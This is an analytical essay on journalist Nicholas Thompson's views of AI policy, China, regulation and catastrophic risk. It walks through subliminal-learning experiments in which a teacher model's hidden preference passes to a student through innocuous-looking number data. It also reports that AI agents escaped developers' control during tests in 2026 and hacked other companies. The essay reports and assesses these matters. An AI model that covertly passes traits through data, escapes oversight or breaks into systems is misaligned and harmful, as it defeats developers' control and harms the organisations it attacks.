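*Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner's June 2024 essay, projects AI's recent improvement until models outperform Nobel Prize winners and build their own successors. Thompson told TechStuff he had never read anything with such a ratio of insight to alienation. He found Aschenbrenner "exceptionally bright" and good company, but he thought it was dangerous to conclude that whoever controls AI will control the world and that the United States must therefore keep it from China.

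Thompson thinks this way of reasoning has encouraged aggressive attempts to slow China's AI industry. He calls these attempts bad policy, though he acknowledges that most people disagree. He was careful not to blame the essay for all of it. The essay can only have strengthened an existing policy, because Congress passed the CHIPS Act, which subsidises American chip-making, in the summer of 2022, and the Biden administration introduced its main restrictions on chip exports to China that October.

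Thompson held this view long before the essay. In 2018 he and Bremmer wrote *The AI Cold War That Threatens Us All* for WIRED, warning that the United States and China were retreating into rival camps. They also feared that AI would strengthen authoritarian rule in China, so Thompson's dislike of confrontation doesn't come from a favorable view of the Chinese government.

He accepts some of the hawks' premises. In April 2025, in Masters of Scale's *From Signalgate to wild tariff swings*, he offered what he considered the most sophisticated defence of President Trump's tariffs. The argument is that a country needs the whole supply chain at home because AI is about to become the most powerful force in the world and its business uses are tied to military ones. Thompson favours free trade and saw "huge flaws" in the argument, but he called it intellectually justifiable. Anyone who accepts those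 premises needs a reason not to slow a rival down, such as that the controls won't work or that they make a war over Taiwan more likely. Thompson told TechStuff that the policies were bad but didn't say which of these reasons he had in mind.

In September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the largest AI models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. Thompson said the veto was "in no small part" because of a fear that regulation would let China get ahead, and that Aschenbrenner's essay had played a small role.

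In his veto message, Newsom objected that the bill covered only the biggest and most expensive models, which might give the public a false sense of security when smaller ones could prove just as dangerous. He also faulted it for ignoring whether anyone would use a system in a high-risk setting. He did not give competition with China as a reason. He may have had reasons he left out, and opponents of the bill may well have used China to win over others. But he did stress that California is home to most of the world's leading AI companies, and he warned against curtailing innovation. Concern for a local industry explains the veto at least as well as competition with China does, and Thompson offered no evidence that China mattered more.

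### What he wants from government

Thompson called SB 1047 the most systematic attempt at regulation so far and regretted the reasoning he believed had defeated it, though he didn't say he would have signed it. In October 2025 he shared a wish list of AI policies with Miriam Vogel, the head of the non-profit EqualAI, on its podcast episode *Nicholas Thompson, CEO of The Atlantic, on Leading The Atlantic*. Elsewhere he has taken positions on individual measures. The clearest concerns payment for publishers, where he sees legislation as a source of leverage and expects it to come from Europe or Australia before the United States.

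He also opposed a federal proposal to bar states from making their own AI laws for ten years, according to a 2025 article by Soumoshree Mukherjee based on another podcast. Mukherjee reports that he found the proposal dangerously inflexible and wanted a competitive market without monopolies. The article also praises the European Union's AI Act for balancing innovation with safety, but it isn't clear whether that judgement is Thompson's or Mukherjee's.

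The title of the EqualAI episode includes Thompson's phrase "AI hurricane coming through". He had used the same image in a 2024 interview with The Verge, saying that his job was to put on a raincoat rather than be angry at the storm. Nilay Patel, the interviewer, objected that people had also treated social media as weather and later wished they had stopped or changed it sooner. Thompson conceded that weather was perhaps "the wrong example", because people do have some control early on. In summer 2026 he told Aspen Digital that publishers have no control over the brakes, and that the people who control them are at the labs or in government.

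## How dangerous does he think AI is, and has his view changed since ChatGPT?

Thompson's main worry is that the people building AI models don't understand them and so can't fully control them. He put this most plainly to students at Washington University on 25 March 2026. According to Student Life, he said he had interviewed Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, and that developers understand how their models work no better than people understand how their own brains work. He said that if you pour data into a big bucket, put a fortune's worth of computer chips around it and stir, you somehow get intelligence, but the developers "don't really know how to control it".

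The bucket metaphor is a fair summary of how training works. Engineers write a procedure that adjusts billions of numbers inside the model until its predictions improve, but nobody writes the rules that the finished model follows. Interpretability researchers try to work out those rules afterwards by studying what happens inside a model when it produces an answer. Thompson has said that this research is falling further behind the race to build AI.

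### The owl experiment

His example is "Subliminal Learning", a 2025 paper by Cloud and colleagues. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) describes the design and reports new versions of it. Researchers tell a language model, the "teacher", that it loves owls. They then show it a few numbers and ask it to continue the sequence with up to ten more, discarding any reply that contains anything except numbers. Finally, they train a second copy of the original model, the "student", on the remaining sequences. The student never sees the instruction about owls, but when asked for its favourite animal, it often names the owl, and owls also turn up in its answers to everyday requests.

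Feng and colleagues tried this with 25,800 number sequences and a teacher that favoured cats. When training could change every part of the student, the student named the cat as its favourite animal 3% of the time. When training could change only a very small add-on to the model, a common shortcut called low-rank adaptation, the figure was 87%. The researchers had thought restricting the training might keep stray preferences out, but it had the opposite effect. Both figures are for the training speed that gave the strongest preference, so 87% is closer to a maximum than a typical result.

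Thompson overstates the result when he says that every bit of the teacher's knowledge passes to the student. The student began as a copy of the same model, so it already had the teacher's knowledge. The researchers had used a line of instructions to give the teacher a preference for an animal, and the student picked up that preference.

The effect also has limits. Feng and colleagues found only weak transfer when the teacher and student came from different base models. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) reports that instructing the teacher in this way produced meaningful transfer in only one of four models. The instructions failed altogether for more complicated ideas, such as "AI is superior to humans". I'm not too reassured by those failures, though, because one change in the training method can move the result from 3% to 87%.

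Even so, he picked a good example. AI companies increasingly use models to write and filter training data for other models and to grade the results. If a preference can pass through data that looks innocent to a human reader, checking the data is not enough to keep it out. A preference for owls is harmless, but developers have a problem if they can read every number in the training set and still not predict what the model will like.

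### Is understanding falling behind?

Researchers still disagree about why subliminal learning happens. Feng and colleagues list several explanations from other teams. One is that making a model more likely to produce the word "owl" also makes it more likely to produce certain unrelated words or numbers, which then carry the preference. Another is that the effect comes from rare points in a sequence where teachers with different preferences would choose different numbers. A third is that the student learns an internal adjustment that has roughly the same effect as the teacher's instruction.

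This fits Thompson's account in that researchers can produce the effect more or less on demand without agreeing on its cause. However, several teams have proposed explanations that others can test, which is progress. His claim that interpretability is falling behind capability is plausible, but a dispute about one experiment can't settle it. That would require comparing how fast understanding and capability grow, and nobody has a good way to measure the two on one scale.

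In *Sam Altman on Where AI Models Go Next, with Nicholas Thompson* (2026), an episode of The Most Interesting Thing in AI, Thompson and Altman first discussed whether understanding of AI is keeping pace with its power. Five weeks later, Thompson and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio discussed early in their conversation whether anyone can understand what happens inside a neural network, according to the episode notes from Atlantic Re:think. Both questions match what Thompson had told the students that March.

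Thompson doesn't give enough support for the step from "they don't understand it" to "they can't control it." He compares AI with the brain, but employers manage their employees tolerably well through rules, supervision and locked doors without knowing how their brains work. A company could try to control a model in the same way, by limiting what it can reach and watching what it does.

Events in the summer of 2026 tested that approach. According to *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* (Futrelle, 2026), OpenAI reported in late July that some of its AI agents had escaped its control during a test and hacked the website of another technology company, Hugging Face. Anthropic and Meta then disclosed that their agents had broken into other companies too.

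These incidents support Thompson's worry about control better than the owl example does, but they don't show that poor interpretability was the cause. Stronger security might have contained the agents, even without any new understanding of how the models work internally.

### Catastrophe and resilience

Thompson has conceded that AI may prove bad for humanity, but he doesn't seem to have publicly estimated the catastrophic risk, meaning the chance that AI causes mass death, human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. He posts so many videos that he may have given an estimate in passing.

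Many other people have given numbers. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reports that Geoffrey Hinton, the first guest on Thompson's podcast, has put the chance of extinction at 10% to 20%, and that Elon Musk has put it as high as 20%. Amodei gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", which could include outcomes short of extinction. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, put the odds of extinction within the next decade at over 10%. Hubinger, whose job is to work on the problem, also said Anthropic still has no plan for keeping superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, under human control. Thompson had told the students something similar six months earlier.

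Without a numerical estimate from Thompson, it is hard to say how worried he is. Everything he has said is consistent with putting the risk at either 1% or 15%.

At Washington University, he asked the students not to be "doomers", an often dismissive word for people who think AI is likely to cause a catastrophe. He told them that one could be very defeatist about what's coming, "but no, human society is very resilient ..."

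That is a reasonable thing to say to undergraduates who are frightened about their careers, because labour markets have absorbed large changes before, although often slowly and with great hardship for particular people. It is a much weaker answer to the worry about control. A resilient society can recover from a disaster only if there are survivors who are still in charge of what happens next, and a catastrophe of the kind defined above may leave no such people.

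Resilience could still help if smaller failures come first and people respond to them. There was some sign of this in 2026. After the reported escape of OpenAI's models, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies, including Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist, asked the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development, according to Fortune (2026). But small failures only help if there is enough time to learn from them before a major one, and if the people who learn from them can act on it.

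Thompson may not have been thinking about extinction when he said this. He mentioned work specifically, and his audience was about to look for jobs. He could also believe that a danger is serious and that despair is a bad response to it. On this reading he isn't contradicting himself, but he hasn't answered his own worry about control either.

In the same talk, he also said that if he were president for a day, he would do everything he could to spread AI's benefits as widely as possible, because society would work better that way. He hopes AI will reduce inequality, but pointed out that the internet had made it worse. This aim is broader than getting AI companies to pay publishers, and it suggests he doesn't think losing control of AI is by far the most urgent problem. However, I wouldn't put much weight on one hypothetical in a talk that covered 11 questions.

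### Between boosters and doomers

On TechStuff in January 2025, Thompson called his position "tech enthusiasm" and said he thinks technology is amazing and makes the world better for people in the long run. He never fully shared the pure optimism of the early WIRED, which he thought suited the technology industry better when its companies were underdogs. Every now and then, he said, he stops and thinks "wait, this is horrifying", then decides that he is enthusiastic and keeps going.

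This is candid, but more a description of his temperament than an argument. He doesn't say what would make him stop. His belief in long-run benefit rests on technologies that humanity has survived, and those are weak evidence about one that might, in the worst case, kill everyone.

His better argument is that people who refuse AI give up the chance to shape it. He compared them to King Canute, who in the legend ordered the tide to turn back. He is right that one person's refusal won't stop AI, but people can also use AI without shaping it. A student who asks ChatGPT for help every day has hardly more say in how OpenAI trains its next model than one who never uses it. Thompson's own influence comes from running a magazine that OpenAI wanted to do business with.

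The comparison also leaves out people who use or even build AI but want it to develop more slowly, such as the employees who signed the July letter. They haven't refused the technology, and they are trying to shape it more directly than most users can.

In October 2025 he gave Molloy a simpler division. He said some people haven't taken the time to understand AI and think it "sucks", while others, including him, have put in lots of time and concluded that "it's amazing, but it scares me". This seems right about Thompson but unfair to many other people. He had already interviewed Hinton, who has spent much longer on AI than Thompson has and is far more alarmed by it, and Gary Marcus, a critic of today's models who has also put in the time.

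In the same interview, Thompson calls AI "a force that could completely obliterate us", where "us" means the media. He goes on to say that AI could destroy publishers' business model and their relationship with readers, and could replicate what they do. The introduction quotes the line without this context, which makes it look like a warning about extinction.

"Tech enthusiasm" is a safer label than "engaged optimism" because Thompson chose it and explained it himself. Student Life put "engaged optimism" in quotation marks in the headline of its report on the March talk, which implies that he said it, but the article never quotes him using it.

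Thompson tells nearly everyone to use AI, so his advice to individuals is close to that of the boosters, who expect AI's benefits to far outweigh its harms and want it built quickly. But he has also told an audience that the builders can't control what they are building, which boosters don't usually say.

### What has changed since ChatGPT

Thompson was more confident in the industry's safeguards before ChatGPT. In Deloitte's *Ignite your AI curiosity with Nick Thompson*, an interview from about 2020, the host asked whether efforts to manage AI's risks could keep pace with the technology. He said he was "very heartened" and could answer much more confidently than four years earlier. He said the industry had gone through a reckoning in 2016 and 2017, every product manager in America was now thinking about the consequences of technology, and every company advanced in AI had an ethics team.

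Even then, he was uneasy about military AI. He said that military decisions have to be explainable, and that the thought of programming an AI system to kill a human should make anyone's stomach churn. But he thought a country that used AI to choose targets would beat one that didn't, so refusing on principle would put a country's own people at risk. He asked whether anyone would ever let an AI order a preemptive nuclear strike. His concerns about systems nobody can explain, and about races that put the cautious at a disadvantage, therefore predate ChatGPT.

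Any account of how Thompson's views developed is weakest for the year after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. His November 2023 panel appearance was about public relations, so it is a poor guide to his views on catastrophe. In the 2024 interviews, he mostly discussed how AI would affect publishing, and when he used the word "existential" that July, he was talking about search engines.

Thompson mentioned loss of control in January 2025, but he was summarising Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay for TechStuff. He described a future AI that builds a model "by itself that we have no control over". He added that Aschenbrenner might be wrong and that people hotly debate whether AI will improve exponentially. The part of the essay he called dangerous was its conclusion about China.

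His January 2026 forecasts were about the economy and give little evidence of his views on catastrophic risk. By that March he was saying in his own voice that developers don't know how to control the AI models that already existed. The clearest change in the record is that developers' growing awareness of the risks reassured him in 2020, but by 2026 their lack of understanding was one of his main worries.

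Some of that difference probably comes from the subject. In 2020 he was talking largely about bias in facial recognition, where a company can compare error rates between groups to see whether it has fixed the problem. There is no comparably simple test for whether a general-purpose model will behave as intended. He also has more reason to discuss losing control of AI in a public lecture on 11 big questions than in an interview about a licensing deal. But I doubt that subject and audience explain all of the difference, because his favourite example comes from a paper that didn't exist before 2025. His enthusiasm for AI seems hardly to have changed.

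It is harder to tell whether the incidents of summer 2026 changed his mind. He discussed technology news almost daily, so he very probably commented on them, but his longer appearances that autumn were about other subjects. The published description of his September interview with Kafka is about the media business. Pantheon's *Building (and keeping up) in the Age of AI* (2026), which announced his 6 October keynote, describes a talk on how AI is changing media, software and the way audiences find information they trust.

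His podcast spent more time on these dangers. After the October episode with Nate Soares, Atlantic Re:think lists one on 18 November with Mazin Gilbert, who runs the Agentic AI Foundation, which develops common standards for agents. They discussed how to prevent rogue agents and who is responsible when an agent makes a mistake. A week later, Thompson and the investor Kai-Fu Lee talked about how Chinese leaders see existential risk. But Thompson had already opened the podcast with Hinton in 2024, so these topics are weak evidence that he has become more worried.
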